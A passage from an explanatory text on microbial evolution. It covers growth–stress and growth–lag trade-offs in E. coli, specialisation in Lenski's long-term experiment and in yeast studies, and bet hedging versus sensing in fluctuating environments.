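Evolution can also shift the balance without destroying RpoS. In a database of laboratory evolution experiments, 36 percent of evolved isolates carry a mutation in RNA polymerase. In *The hallmarks of a tradeoff in transcriptomes that balances stress and growth functions*, Dalldorf, Rychel and colleagues (2024) put 12 of these mutations into normal *E. coli*, one at a time. Eleven shifted gene activity from stress towards growth, and ten sped up growth. The two that didn't speed up growth had first appeared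 in bacteria evolving to tolerate heat or a toxic chemical. On average, the activity of genes under RpoS fell by about 20 percent, compared with 4 percent for genes under RpoD.

The trade-off is only partial, however. Across a large collection of samples, the activity of the main stress genes and that of the ribosome genes had a correlation of −0.57 in ordinary strains and −0.39 in evolved ones. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in one set that differences in the other account for, which is about a third in ordinary strains and only 15 percent in evolved ones. Cells therefore have a good deal of room to change the activity of one set without changing that of the other.

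*E. coli* reduced its general protection against stress as it evolved at high temperature. Rychel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Laboratory Evolution Reveals Transcriptional Mechanisms Underlying Thermal Adaptation of Escherichia coli*, started from a strain that had already evolved at 42°C and obtained six strains that grow at up to 45.3°C, which kills normal cells. In these strains, the general protection genes controlled by RpoS were much less active, while the heat-shock genes controlled by sigma-32 were slightly more active than before. The strains grew about as fast as normal cells at 37°C and only slightly slower at 30°C.

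A cell that constantly faces one stress seems to do better with a specific response than with protection against everything. The six strains are weak evidence for this because they all inherited the same broken *rpoS* gene from their common ancestor. Each also carried 60 to 126 mutations, and Rychel and colleagues caution that some of the changes may be due to drift. But other strains from the 42°C experiment lacked the *rpoS* mutation and had still turned down their RpoS genes.

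### Hours lost after a change of food

A fast-growing cell can also suffer from too much of the wrong protein. In *A universal trade-off between growth and lag in fluctuating environments*, Basan, Honda and colleagues (2020) abruptly moved growing *E. coli* from foods such as glucose to fermentation products such as acetate. The cells often stopped growing for hours, and the faster they had grown before the move, the longer this lag lasted. The same relation held for many other pairs of foods, and for *Bacillus subtilis* and baker's yeast.

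The lag arises because a cell living on acetate has to run glycolysis backwards to make the sugars it needs as building material. Most steps work in both directions, but a few require a separate enzyme for each direction. PFK, for example, uses ATP to attach a phosphate group to a sugar, and a different enzyme removes it. A cell that has been growing fast on glucose has many forward enzymes and few reverse ones. After the switch to acetate, the forward enzymes undo the work of the reverse enzymes and waste ATP. Sugars stay scarce, so the cell can hardly make the enzymes that would end the lag.

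A rough calculation shows why the last bit of growth speed lengthens the lag so much. Schink, Christodoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Glycolysis/gluconeogenesis specialization in microbes is driven by biochemical constraints of flux sensing*, report that the reverse enzymes decline linearly as growth on sugars gets faster. Suppose that they would run out at a growth rate of 1.1 per hour and that halving them doubles the lag. If a cell growing at 0.9 per hour has a lag of five hours, about what *E. coli* needs after glucose, then a cell growing at 0.6 per hour has a lag of two hours.

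If both cells then grow on acetate at 0.4 per hour, the faster one's three extra hours of lag cancel the growth advantage it gained in four hours on glucose. It grows more overall only if the glucose lasts longer than that.

It is less obvious why the cell doesn't keep more of the few reverse enzymes it needs. Schink and colleagues used a model to show that part of the problem is sensing. The cell detects which way the pathway should run from the levels of two intermediates, but both levels collapse after a switch. Regulation then defaults to one direction. In *E. coli*, that direction suits glucose, so the switch from acetate to glucose takes only minutes. In the model, speeding up switches both to and from glucose slows growth or wastes more ATP.

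Schink and colleagues adjusted the model to reproduce *E. coli*'s lag, so its agreement with that lag doesn't test it. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that prefers foods like acetate, was a better test. Its long lags occur when it switches to sugars, as the model would suggest for a species with the opposite preference.

*Phenotypic bistability in Escherichia coli's central carbon metabolism* interprets the lag differently, finding that a few cells make the switch while the rest go dormant. If one cell in eight resumed growth at once and doubled every two hours, the growing cells would need six hours to match the original population. In this account too, cells that grow very fast on glucose are less likely to switch.

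According to Harvard Medical School's *Universal Trade-off*, several simple mutations let *E. coli* grow much faster in particular conditions but make it worse at adapting to new ones. These mutants are good evidence that normal cells evolved to give up some growth in exchange for adaptability, provided that wild *E. coli* often faces such changes in conditions.

The same trade-off can let two species coexist. Zhu and Dai (2024), in *Shaping of microbial phenotypes by trade-offs*, describe an *Acinetobacter* species that drives out a *Pseudomonas* when they live on either of two amino acids alone. When both amino acids are present, the two species survive together because the *Pseudomonas* switches much faster from one amino acid to the other.

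### Dying faster without food

When no new food arrives, fast growth has a different cost. Biselli, Schink and Gerland (2020), in *Slower growth of Escherichia coli leads to longer survival in carbon starvation*, grew *E. coli* on various foods that supported a 15-fold range of growth rates. They then washed the cells, left them without food and counted the survivors over several days. Cells from the richest medium died more than five times as fast as cells grown on mannose, a poor sugar. The death rate depended on how fast the cells had grown, whichever food they had grown on, and came to roughly

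γ = 0.21 × *e*<sup>μ</sup> per day

where μ is the earlier growth rate per hour. A mutant that grew about 30 percent faster than normal on glycerol also died faster, in line with the same curve.

Starving cells live on nutrients that leak from dead cells. Biselli and colleagues found that cells that had grown fast were larger and left more food behind when they died, but they also used much more to stay alive. The cells that had grown slowest needed 0.16 femtomoles of glycerol a day and the fastest needed 0.81, a fivefold difference, while the food that a dead cell provided only doubled. RpoS explains part of this, since the death rate rose less steeply with earlier growth rate in mutants without it.

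To find the best growth rate for bacteria that alternate between feast and famine, Biselli and colleagues subtracted the losses during famine from the growth during feast. If the feast lasts *T*<sub>+</sub> and the famine *T*<sub>−</sub>, the best rate is ln(114 × *T*<sub>+</sub>/*T*<sub>−</sub>) per hour. The table gives this rate for a three-hour feast, capped at 2.2 per hour, about the fastest *E. coli* can grow.

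| Famine after a three-hour feast | Best growth rate (per hour) | Population after one cycle, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 36 hours | 2.2 | 43 |
| 3 days | 1.56 | 5.4 |
| 6 days | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 12 days | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Biselli and colleagues use a best growth rate of 0.86 to argue that starvation strongly favours slow growth. They give this rate for a famine of three days, but their formula gives it for six. In their model, however, a population whose best rate is below 1.0 shrinks in every cycle even when it grows at that rate, so a lineage that went through only such cycles would die out. For a lineage that persists, the model can justify holding growth to about half the maximum, but not much lower.

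Slow growth doesn't protect bacteria equally against every danger. Miyahara, Signorino-Gelo and colleagues (2026), in *Survival of ampicillin-treated uropathogenic Escherichia coli is independent of single-cell growth rates*, filmed individual cells of a strain from a human infection before, during and after treatment with ampicillin. Of the 24 survivors in a rich medium, 20 had been growing and dividing normally. All 17 slow-growing cells died, as did 12 of the 16 that weren't growing, and RpoS made no difference to survival. Biologists have long assumed that the few cells that survive antibiotics are ones that had stopped growing, since many of these drugs attack processes that growing cells need.

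Survival therefore doesn't require slow growth, but not growing at all may help somewhat. Non-growing cells made up 4 of the 24 survivors and only about 12 of the 351 tracked lineages that died. Slowing the growth of the whole culture raised survival 250- to 700-fold when the researchers counted survivors on plates, but only about 3.5-fold when they counted them under the microscope. Plating probably kills many injured cells that could otherwise recover, since a gentler method found about 50 times as many survivors in the faster-growing culture.

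### Reading trade-offs from a graph

Biologists often describe such conflicts with a Pareto front, the curve of best compromises used earlier to analyze the heat-shock response. A cell on the front cannot improve one trait without getting worse at another.

Fernandez Fuentes, Manfredi and colleagues (2021), in *Pareto optimality between growth-rate and lag-time couples metabolic noise to phenotypic heterogeneity*, measured growth rate and lag in thousands of genetically identical *E. coli* colonies. On glucose, most colonies lay near the outer edge of the data, where faster growth went with a longer lag. The researchers interpreted this edge as a Pareto front, but any cloud of points has an outer edge, even one produced by chance. In a rich medium, growth rate and lag were uncorrelated.

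In 2012, Oren Shoval, Uri Alon and colleagues proposed a way to detect fronts from the shape of the data, without measuring performance. They assumed that each task has one ideal set of traits, called an archetype, and that performance falls with distance from it. With two tasks, the best compromises lie on the straight line between the two archetypes, because any point off the line is further from both archetypes than the nearest point on the line. With three tasks, the best compromises fill a triangle. Shoval and colleagues found lines and triangles in data ranging from bacterial gene expression to the bodies of Darwin's finches.

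Shared ancestry can produce the same shapes. Suppose three ancestral species drift apart at random and each leaves 30 descendants that still resemble it. On a graph of two traits, the 90 species form three clusters, which look like the corners of a triangle. A statistical test that assumes 90 independent cases will give a statistically significant result for the triangle, although there are only three independent cases and any three points form a triangle.

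In 2021, Mengyi Sun and Jianzhi Zhang tested the software used for this kind of analysis on real and simulated data in which selection had not optimised the traits. The software still reported Pareto fronts very often, partly because of shared ancestry and partly because the method leaves the analyst many choices. A triangle in trait data therefore justifies looking for a trade-off but is poor evidence that one exists.

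### Which trade-offs can a mutation remove?

A more informative test is to change the organism and see whether it can cross the supposed front. No mutation can make the fractions of the protein budget add up to more than one, but a mutation that makes an enzyme twice as fast frees half the protein the cell devotes to that enzyme. So the budget forces a trade-off only between cells whose proteins work equally well.

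The lag after a change of food seems to be partly due to physical constraints. Reversing glycolysis requires separate enzymes for its irreversible steps, and running both sets at once wastes ATP. *Pseudomonas* shows that evolution can change which switch is slow, but the model of Schink and colleagues suggests that it can't make both switches fast without some other disadvantage. A population can still reduce the trade-off by mixing cells with short and long lags.

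The heat-adapted strains gained the ability to grow at 45°C and still grew almost as well as before at 37°C, so their ancestor can't have been on the Pareto front for those two traits. They may have lost resistance to other stresses instead. Rychel and colleagues expect that disabling RpoS has serious drawbacks outside the experiment.

Whether faster growth requires the loss of RpoS depends on the strain. *Polymorphism and selection of rpoS in pathogenic Escherichia coli* describes 30 mutants of one pathogenic strain that grew better on succinate, a food that many strains use poorly. Most had lost RpoS, but five had no mutation in the *rpoS* gene and may have improved without losing stress resistance. Researchers could not obtain mutants like these five from the common laboratory strain K-12.

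## Does a constant environment breed specialists?

Some bacteria seem able to grow faster on one food without losing resistance to stress, so improvement in one condition need not cause losses in others. But a lineage that spends thousands of generations in one environment may lose its other abilities anyway, because selection no longer maintains them.

Specialists do well in few conditions and generalists in many. A generalist doesn't necessarily sacrifice performance in the most common condition to do well in others, because a mutation can help in every condition.

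### Two routes to specialisation

Many cave animals have lost their sight. *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli* (Cooper, 2000) uses them to illustrate two ways a lineage can lose an ability. One is antagonistic pleiotropy, in which a single mutation affects several traits (pleiotropy) and is helpful in one environment but harmful in another. Eyes may be a liability in the dark because they are prone to injury and infection, so a mutation that removes them would help in the cave and harm outside it. Similarly, *rpoS* mutations in bacteria speed up growth but remove stress resistance.

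Alternatively, eyes may be useless in the dark but not harmful. Mutations that damage them then do no harm in the cave, so selection doesn't remove them and they build up over the generations, a process called mutation accumulation. In that case, the lineage could have kept its sight at no disadvantage in the cave if it had gone outside often enough, whereas under antagonistic pleiotropy, adapting to one environment makes a lineage less fit in the other.

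The two routes should produce different patterns of loss. Antagonistic pleiotropy should cause most of its losses while helpful mutations are spreading fastest, usually early on. It should also tend to remove the same abilities from separate populations that adapt through similar mutations.

Harmless mutations should instead accumulate at a steady rate that depends only on how often they arise. If each of *N* cells has a chance *u* of acquiring one, then *Nu* appear each generation. Each has a 1/*N* chance of taking over the population by drift, so on average *u* of them take over per generation, however large the population is. A lineage that mutates a hundred times as often should therefore lose unused abilities a hundred times as fast. The most direct test is to put a single mutation into the ancestor and measure its effect in both environments.

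### Twelve populations on glucose

Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment has followed 12 populations of *E. coli* since 1988. Each lives in a flask at 37°C with glucose as its intended food. Every day, the researchers move 1 percent of each culture to fresh medium. After 20,000 generations, fitness on glucose had risen by about 70 percent.

Cooper tested what else the bacteria could still eat, in work that he and Lenski also published as a paper in 2000. He used plates in which each well holds a different nutrient and a dye that changes colour as cells respire. Of the 64 nutrients that gave useful readings, the populations as a group had become worse at using nine after 2,000 generations, 16 after 10,000, and still 16 after 20,000. The losses had come early and in parallel, as antagonistic pleiotropy predicts.

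Three populations had meanwhile become mutators, meaning that defects in DNA repair had raised their mutation rates about a hundredfold. Cooper estimated that if an ordinary population had accumulated one detectable harmless loss in 10,000 generations, these three should have had about 76, 70 and 15 by then. Yet they had lost no more abilities than the others, and the difference was still not significant at 20,000 generations.

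There was also direct evidence for one nutrient, the sugar ribose. All 12 populations lost the ability to use it within 2,000 generations. A mobile piece of DNA beside the ribose genes made deletions there extremely common, and mutants whose only change was such a deletion grew slightly better on glucose.

### A test that failed on glucose

In *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, Leiby and Marx (2014) repeated the dye test and found that it was wrong for glucose. Respiration on glucose appeared to have declined, although the populations grew on glucose much faster than their ancestor did. One population had evolved to eat citrate, another ingredient of the medium, but its citrate reading was no higher than those of populations that couldn't eat it.

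They then measured growth directly, in shaken plates with nearly the same medium as the long-term experiment. Of 702 combinations of strain and nutrient, 156 showed respiration without growth and 11 showed growth without respiration. In the rest, respiration explained only 18 percent of the variation in growth rate. The evolved cells had apparently become worse at changing the dye's colour in the unshaken plates of the original test. Such a general decline would look like an early, parallel loss of many separate abilities.

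The growth measurements gave a different picture. Each count below is one strain on one nutrient, compared with the ancestor.

| Strains | Generations | Faster growth | Slower growth | Share slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mutation rate | 20,000 | 118 | 58 | 33% |
| Ordinary mutation rate | 50,000 | 80 | 52 | 39% |
| Mutators | 20,000 | 47 | 41 | 47% |
| Mutators | 50,000 | 39 | 115 | 75% |

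At 20,000 generations, even the mutators had improved on more nutrients than they had got worse on. By 50,000, five of the seven mutator strains grew more slowly, or not at all, on almost every alternative nutrient. The earlier comparison of mutators with other populations was therefore made too early to show much. Leiby and Marx had mostly chosen nutrients on which the dye test had shown losses, which should have made specialisation easier to find.

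Growth at a lower temperature suggests that mutations had made the mutators' proteins less stable. Most random changes to a protein destabilize its fold, and cooler conditions can partly compensate for that. At 50,000 generations, mutators did better relative to the ancestor at 30°C than at 37°C in 98 cases and worse in 37 cases, although they had evolved at 37°C. The other strains split almost evenly, 56 to 57. Cooling also restored growth in 35 of the 61 cases in which a mutator had stopped growing on a food.

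Leiby and Marx conclude that mutation accumulation was the main cause of specialisation in the experiment, which is convincing for the populations with high mutation rates. The more important result for populations with ordinary mutation rates is that they specialised so little in 50,000 generations.

Antagonistic pleiotropy still explains some losses. Neither the ribose result nor the loss of growth at extreme temperatures depends on the dye test alone. Cooper, Bennett and Lenski (2001) measured growth rates directly in *Evolution of Thermal Dependence of Growth Rate of Escherichia coli Populations*. The populations had improved at moderate temperatures and declined at very high and very low ones, mostly within the first 2,000 generations, and the mutator populations had not declined more than the rest. Cooper (2014) describes most of the early changes in *The Origins of Specialization*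 as side effects of selection that widened the range of conditions for growth in some ways and narrowed it in others.

### Unplanned foods

The bacteria got better at using foods they had not been given for decades, perhaps partly because a mutation that helps on glucose often helps on other foods too. For instance, several sugars enter the cell through the same uptake system as glucose.

The environment was also less constant than it looks. The cells use up the glucose within a few hours and spend the rest of the day without it. They excrete acetate, and dead cells leak other nutrients. At 20,000 generations, the strongest and most widespread improvement was on acetate. In one population, two types have coexisted for tens of thousands of generations. One grows fast on glucose but tends to burst when starved, and the other feeds on its remains. Selection may therefore have maintained several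 abilities that seemed unused.

These hidden foods may also explain a failed prediction. Leiby and Marx expected the populations to decline most on nutrients that *E. coli* processes very differently from glucose. They measured that difference with a model of the bacterium's metabolism and found no significant relation between it and the declines, many of which were on other sugars.

### How predictable are the costs?

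Twelve populations are too few to show how much the side effects of adaptation depend on chance. A larger experiment with baker's yeast started 20 populations in each of 11 environments and ran for about 700 generations. Most populations gained fitness in their home environment and lost it in some others. Across eight test conditions, the home environment explained on average about a third of the variation in fitness elsewhere. Almost all the rest came from the mutations each population happened to acquire.

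The largest fitness losses in this experiment were caused by a toxin. The ancestor carried a virus that makes the toxin and protects its host from it. Many evolved lines had lost the virus, and in some conditions their fitness was 10 to 40 percent lower than the ancestor's because the ancestor was poisoning them. This disadvantage disappeared when they competed against an ancestor without the virus, so they hadn't become worse at growing in those conditions. As with the dye test, part of the apparent specialisation came from how the researchers measured it.

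Among haploid lines that still had the virus, fitness tended to fall as salt, acidity or temperature moved further from the home environment. Yet nearly every home environment also produced some lines that improved across the whole range tested. The clearest exception was the lines that adapted to acid, which all did worse in the most alkaline medium. Generalists are therefore often possible, but they need the rarer mutations that help in many conditions.

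Bakerlee, Phillips and colleagues (2021) followed the side effects over time in *Dynamics and variability in the pleiotropic effects of adaptation*. They gave each yeast population its own DNA barcode, a short tag used to count many competing types at once by sequencing. They analysed 153 populations from three environments, testing each in five conditions every 200 generations for 1,000 generations.

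Specialisation was rare, and most populations improved in most conditions. The main exception was growth at 21°C, which often got worse. Populations from the same environment developed a recognisable pattern of gains and losses within about 600 generations. But fitness in other conditions varied more between populations than fitness in their home environment did, and this variation generally grew with time.

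Some of the side effects also reversed. Fitness clearly changed direction between the first and second halves of the experiment in 17 percent of the measurements away from home, compared with 3 percent at home. In 71 percent of the reversals away from home, an early gain turned into a later loss. A population that looks like a generalist in a short experiment could therefore have become more specialised if the experiment had continued.

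### Traits that selection doesn't see

A single mutation can have harmful effects that don't appear in the environment where it evolved. *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy* (Kinsler, Geiler-Samerotte and Petrov, 2020) measured the fitness of 292 yeast mutants in 45 environments. The mutants had evolved where glucose was scarce, and each typically carried one helpful mutation. Many of these mutations affected the same two signalling pathways. In conditions similar to those the mutants evolved in, a few inferred traits predicted their fitness.

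The model works by multiplication and addition:

fitness = sum over all traits of (the mutation's effect on the trait × the trait's importance in that environment)

Suppose two mutations improve the same trait by 1, and the second also worsens another trait by 1. If the traits have importances of 1 and 0.05 in the home environment, the mutants' advantages there are 1.00 and 0.95, which are hard to tell apart. If the importances are 0.2 and 2 in salty medium, the first mutant has an advantage of 0.2 and the second a disadvantage of 1.8.

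Real mutants can differ from their ancestor this much. Mutants with a disabled *IRA1* gene outgrew their ancestor in their home environment, but in medium with a lot of potassium chloride, their numbers relative to the ancestor fell by about 95 percent in each two-day cycle.

Two things could explain why so few traits mattered in the home environment. Selection might have picked out unusual mutations whose many side effects were unimportant there but would all become important elsewhere. Or each environment might make only a few traits important, and a different few each time. To find out which, Ghosh, Kinsler and colleagues (2026), in *Genotype-fitness mapping of adaptive mutants reveals shifting low-dimensional structure across divergent environments*, tested about 4,000 mutants in about 20 slight variations on each of three quite different base conditions.

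The results favoured the second explanation. Three or four traits explained much of the variation in fitness around each base condition, and these sets of traits only partly overlapped between conditions. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a few functions limit growth in any one environment, much as a single scarce nutrient can. Selection improves those functions regardless of side effects on the others. The harm a mutation does in another environment would then depend on which functions become limiting there, and measurements in the original environment would reveal little about it.

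In *Does adaption require a complex symphony*, Udekwu and Marx (2026) point out that the study covers only the first, strongly helpful mutations of an adapting population. Broader collections of mutants show about a hundred distinct patterns of fitness across environments. All the tests also took place in liquid culture, where cells don't need many of the abilities they use in nature.

Early mutations may also be unusually versatile. *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations* (2018) reports in its title that few new mutations help on one carbon source and harm on another. *A high-resolution two-step evolution experiment in yeast* (2024) describes yeast that ferment glucose and then switch to respiration in each cycle. Of the first helpful mutations, 85 percent improved both phases. When some of these mutants evolved further, their later adaptations were more often confined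 to particular phases. Together with the reversals that Bakerlee and colleagues saw, this suggests that a population uses up its broadly useful mutations first and specialises later.

### When conditions alternate

Wild microbes rarely live in a nearly constant environment. Nguyen, Lara-Gutiérrez and Stocker (2020), in *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*, report that small patches of nutrients in the sea disperse within 10 to 20 minutes, while the amount of water in dry soils varies over months. Most bacteria would meet many of these nutrient patches in a single generation. If bacteria doubled once a day, a three-month drought would last about 90 generations, long enough for selection to favour drought specialists.

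*Different levels of catabolite repression optimize growth in stable and variable environments* (New et al., 2014) describes a trade-off in yeast between growing fast on glucose and switching quickly to another sugar. Yeast growing on glucose shuts down the genes for using other sugars, such as maltose. Tight repression of these genes allows fast growth on glucose but causes a long lag after a switch. Mutants with looser repression switched sooner and did better when the sugars alternated, but they grew more slowly when conditions were stable.

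Laboratory selection on chemotaxis shows a similar conflict between swimming and growing, which compete for the cell's resources. Fraebel and colleagues (2017), in *Environment determines evolutionary trajectory in a constrained phenotypic space*, repeatedly selected the *E. coli* that spread fastest through soft agar. To spread, the cells have to multiply as they swim outward. In a rich medium, the bacteria evolved to swim faster but grow more slowly, and in a poor medium they evolved the reverse.

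A cell can partly avoid the compromise if it needs the two abilities at different times. Yi and Dean (2016), in *Phenotypic plasticity as an adaptation to a functional trade-off*, alternated between letting *E. coli* grow until its food ran out and selecting the cells that were best at chemotaxis. At first the bacteria evolved to swim faster but grew more slowly. Later, a change of one amino acid in a regulator of the swimming genes made the cells swim less while they were growing fast, and more of them became motile as the food ran low. This plasticity eased a trade-off between growth and swimming that had looked unavoidable while the cells used one setting throughout.

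A single enzyme can face the same kind of compromise. *Experimental evolution reveals bifunctional genetic solutions to loss of trpF* (2026) used *Salmonella* bacteria that lacked an enzyme for making the amino acid tryptophan. The medium allowed some growth until a nutrient ran out, after which only cells that could compensate for the missing enzyme kept growing. Mutations in either of two other genes restored growth. The study argues that alternating demands favour genes that serve two functions acceptably, even if they are best at neither. A mutant could grow somewhat more slowly at first and still succeed, provided that it made up the difference before the medium was exhausted.

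These cases suggest that a generalist is likely to perform worse than a specialist when two tasks draw on the same limited resources, or when one enzyme or regulatory setting has to serve both. The disadvantage shrinks if the cell can switch between settings in time. There may be no disadvantage at all if the same functions limit growth in both conditions, as seems common among the early mutations in yeast.

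Competition can also determine whether a generalist evolves. In *Competition constrains parasite adaptation to thermal heterogeneity* (2026), bacteria-infecting viruses alternated between 37 and 42°C. The changing temperature selected for generalists when a virus evolved alone, but a rival virus in the same culture constrained this adaptation. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar case in two bacterial species whose food alternated daily. Both populations seemed stable for 12 days, but a week later one species was extinct. The survivor, *Pseudomonas putida*, had repeatedly evolved faster growth, while the other species had acquired no mutations.

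### When specialists win in a changing environment

If conditions change quickly enough, a mutation's fate should depend on its average effect on growth across them. If they change very slowly, a mutation can take over the population before the conditions in which it is harmful arrive. Between these extremes, a mutation goes through each condition several times as it spreads. In *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments*, McEnany and Good (2026) used mathematics and simulations to show that selection in large populations can then favour specialists, even over generalists with somewhat higher average growth.

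The advantage comes from later mutations. A specialist that appears at the start of a good period multiplies quickly, so its descendants have more chances to acquire another helpful mutation. That mutation then helps them survive the bad period, and they may acquire yet another when good conditions return. This effect is absent in small populations, where helpful mutations seldom compete.

For a rare specialist among competing generalists, McEnany and Good estimate that its chance of taking over exceeds that of a generalist with the same average by a factor of about

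*e*<sup>Δ*s*τ/2</sup>/(Δ*s*τ)

Here Δ*s* is how far the specialist's growth advantage rises above its average in the good condition and falls below it in the bad one. τ is the length of each period in generations. If Δ*s* is 5 percent and each period lasts 200 generations, Δ*s*τ is 10 and the specialist is about 15 times as likely to take over. The estimate applies only when Δ*s*τ is large and conditions still change many times before the mutation takes over.

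This complicates the earlier comparison of a tuned and a hedged type, in which the type with the higher long-run growth rate always won. That comparison assumed that neither type would change. In a large population that is still adapting, a type with a lower growth rate can still win because its descendants improve sooner. Alternating conditions therefore don't guarantee hedged designs.

It is less clear how long the advantage lasts. The model assumes a constant supply of helpful mutations as the population adapts, but the yeast experiments suggest that broadly useful mutations run out first.

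## When does bet hedging beat sensing?

Genetically identical cells can differ in phenotype, meaning their form and behaviour, so some cells in a population can be ready for conditions that haven't arrived yet. If the cells take on these phenotypes at random, without a cue, the population may be bet hedging, a strategy that lowers average success but makes success vary less over time. The alternative is plasticity, in which each cell senses the conditions and changes to suit them, but sensing requires machinery, takes time and sometimes gives the wrong result.

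### Why the highest average loses

Suppose a population of bacteria lives through a series of rounds. Growing cells triple in a good round and all die in a bad one, while dormant cells neither multiply nor die. One round in five is bad, at random, and the cells have no warning. At the start of each round, a fixed share *g* of the population grows and the rest stays dormant, so the population multiplies by 1 + 2*g* in a good round and by 1 − *g* in a bad one.

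If 70 percent of the cells grow, these factors are 2.4 and 0.3. Over ten rounds with two bad ones, the population multiplies by 2.4 eight times and by 0.3 twice, in whatever order, and ends up 99 times as large. That is the same as multiplying by 1.58 in every round. This typical factor is the geometric mean, and over many rounds it approaches

(1 + 2*g*)<sup>0.8</sup> × (1 − *g*)<sup>0.2</sup>

| Share growing | Good round | Bad round | Average of one round | Long-run growth per round |
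|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.70 | 1.52 |
| 70% | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.98 | 1.58 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 0.1 | 2.26 | 1.44 |
| 99% | 2.98 | 0.01 | 2.39 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 0 | 2.40 | dies out |

Setting the slope of the logarithm of long-run growth to zero gives 1.6/(1 + 2*g*) = 0.2/(1 − *g*), so the best share is exactly *g* = 0.7.

A population in which every cell grows has the highest average growth in a single round, but it is certain to die out eventually. It has an 11 percent chance of lasting ten rounds, and if it does, it reaches 59,000 times its original size. The high average comes entirely from the few populations that happen to survive.

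Hedging helps here only because a bad round hits all the cells at once. If one in five growing cells died in every round instead, an all-growing population would multiply by 2.4 per round and dormancy would be a waste. *The fitness value of information* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2018) illustrates the difference with a herd of grazing animals, for which predation is mostly an individual risk and drought mostly a shared one.

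Bet hedging also helps only if the wrong phenotype does badly enough. If more than 27 percent of growing cells survived the bad rounds, the bacteria would do best with no dormant cells. Or suppose there are two environments and two phenotypes, and the wrong phenotype still multiplies 90 percent as much as the right one. A mixture is then best, by Bergstrom and Lachmann's formula, only if each environment occurs between 47 and 53 percent of the time. Outside that range, every individual should have the phenotype that suits the more common environment.

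### Seeds and bets

The ecologist Dan Cohen solved this problem for annual plants in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966). In his model, a seed can either germinate and produce new seeds, how many depending on the year, or stay in the soil, where it may die. He derived the share of seeds that should germinate to maximize long-term growth.

Some seeds should germinate if the average yield of a germinating seed exceeds a dormant seed's chance of survival, and some should stay dormant if the harmonic mean of the yield is below that chance. The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal, so the worst years affect it most. The 27 percent threshold for the bacteria follows from the same condition.

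Rees (1994) explains that when a successful plant produces many seeds, the best share of seeds to germinate is roughly the probability of a good year. Likewise, if the growing bacteria multiplied a hundredfold in good rounds instead of threefold, their best share would rise from 70 to just under 80 percent.

Kelly (1956) reached the same principle ten years before Cohen by studying gambling in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. His gambler bets at even odds on games between equal teams and receives tips about the results over an unreliable wire. If the tips are right 80 percent of the time, betting everything on each tip gives the highest average winnings, but the gambler will eventually go broke. His money grows fastest in the long run, by about 21 percent per bet, if he bets 60 percent of it each time.

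Kelly also described when this advice fails. A gambler who may bet only one dollar a week, and may not reinvest the winnings, should choose the bet with the highest average return. Reproducing cells resemble a gambler who reinvests, because the survivors of one round are the stake for the next.

### Paying for a sensor

If the bacteria could tell in advance which rounds would be bad, they would all grow in good rounds and stay dormant in bad ones. The population would then multiply by 2.41 per round in the long run instead of 1.58. Sensing would be worthwhile even if it reduced the growth factor in every round by up to a third.

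Whether bet hedging beats sensing depends on how often conditions change. In 2005, Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler compared the two strategies in a model where each environment has one phenotype that grows fastest. Sensing cells switch to that phenotype after a change, but their sensors slow their growth all the time. Bet-hedging cells switch at random, at the same rate in every environment. They need no sensor, but some of them are always switching to the wrong phenotype. After a change, the population also has to wait for its few well-suited cells to multiply.

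When two environments alternate, random switching reduces the long-run growth rate by about

*H* + (1/τ) × ln(1 + Δ/2*H*)

Here *H* is the switching rate, τ is the average time between changes, and Δ is the difference in growth rate between the right and the wrong phenotype. The first term is the loss from cells that switch needlessly, and the second is the loss from waiting after a change.

Suppose the right phenotype grows at a rate of 1 per hour, the wrong one doesn't grow, and the environment changes every 100 hours on average. The population then loses 4.9 percent of its growth if cells switch phenotype at a rate of 0.01 per hour. It loses about 12 percent if they switch ten times as often, and 6.3 percent if they switch a tenth as often. The best switching rate is 1/τ, where τ is the average time between environmental changes, and it is safer to switch too rarely than too often.

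With more than two environments, cells should switch most often to the phenotypes suited to the environments that most often come next, so the best switching rates match the statistics of the environment. Kardar notes in a commentary that Thattai and van Oudenaarden had also found numerically that a population grows fastest when its switching rate is similar to the rate of environmental change.

Maloney, Ye and colleagues (2026) proved in *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds* that, in the extreme case where every mismatched organism dies, the share of the population that should switch over any period equals the probability that the environment changes in that period. This holds even if one environment is much richer than the other. In their more realistic simulations, very fast fluctuations favoured no variation. An organism that lives through many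 fluctuations experiences close to average conditions, so it does best if it is suited to them.

The formula also gives the most that a sensor can slow growth and still be worth having. For a perfectly accurate sensor that acts at once, with the growth rates above, the limits are:

| Average time between changes | Largest slowdown worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 20 hours | 17% |
| 100 hours | 4.9% |
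| 1,000 hours | 0.7% |

Random switching beats sensing when changes are rare, because a cell has to maintain its sensor all the time but benefits from it only around a change. A sensor that slowed growth by 1 percent would be worth having only if the environment changed at least once every four weeks or so. Sensing is more useful when the next environment is harder to predict. With 100 hours between changes, the largest slowdown at which a sensor is still worth having would rise from 4.9 to 6.3 percent if there were five environments instead of two and any of the other four could come next, because random switchers would have to divide their population among more phenotypes.

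When the environment rarely changes, a mutant that never switches could take over between changes because it grows slightly faster than the rest, leaving the population unprepared. At the best switching rate, however, its growth advantage is only 1/τ, where τ is the usual interval between changes. It would therefore need about 21τ without a change to go from one cell in a billion to half the population. Kussell and Leibler concluded that selection can maintain random switching, although an exceptionally long stable period could destroy it.

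### What a cue is worth

Real cues are seldom perfect, and Cohen soon extended his plant model to include imperfect ones. In *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment when a correlation may exist*, he considered organisms that receive some information about future conditions.

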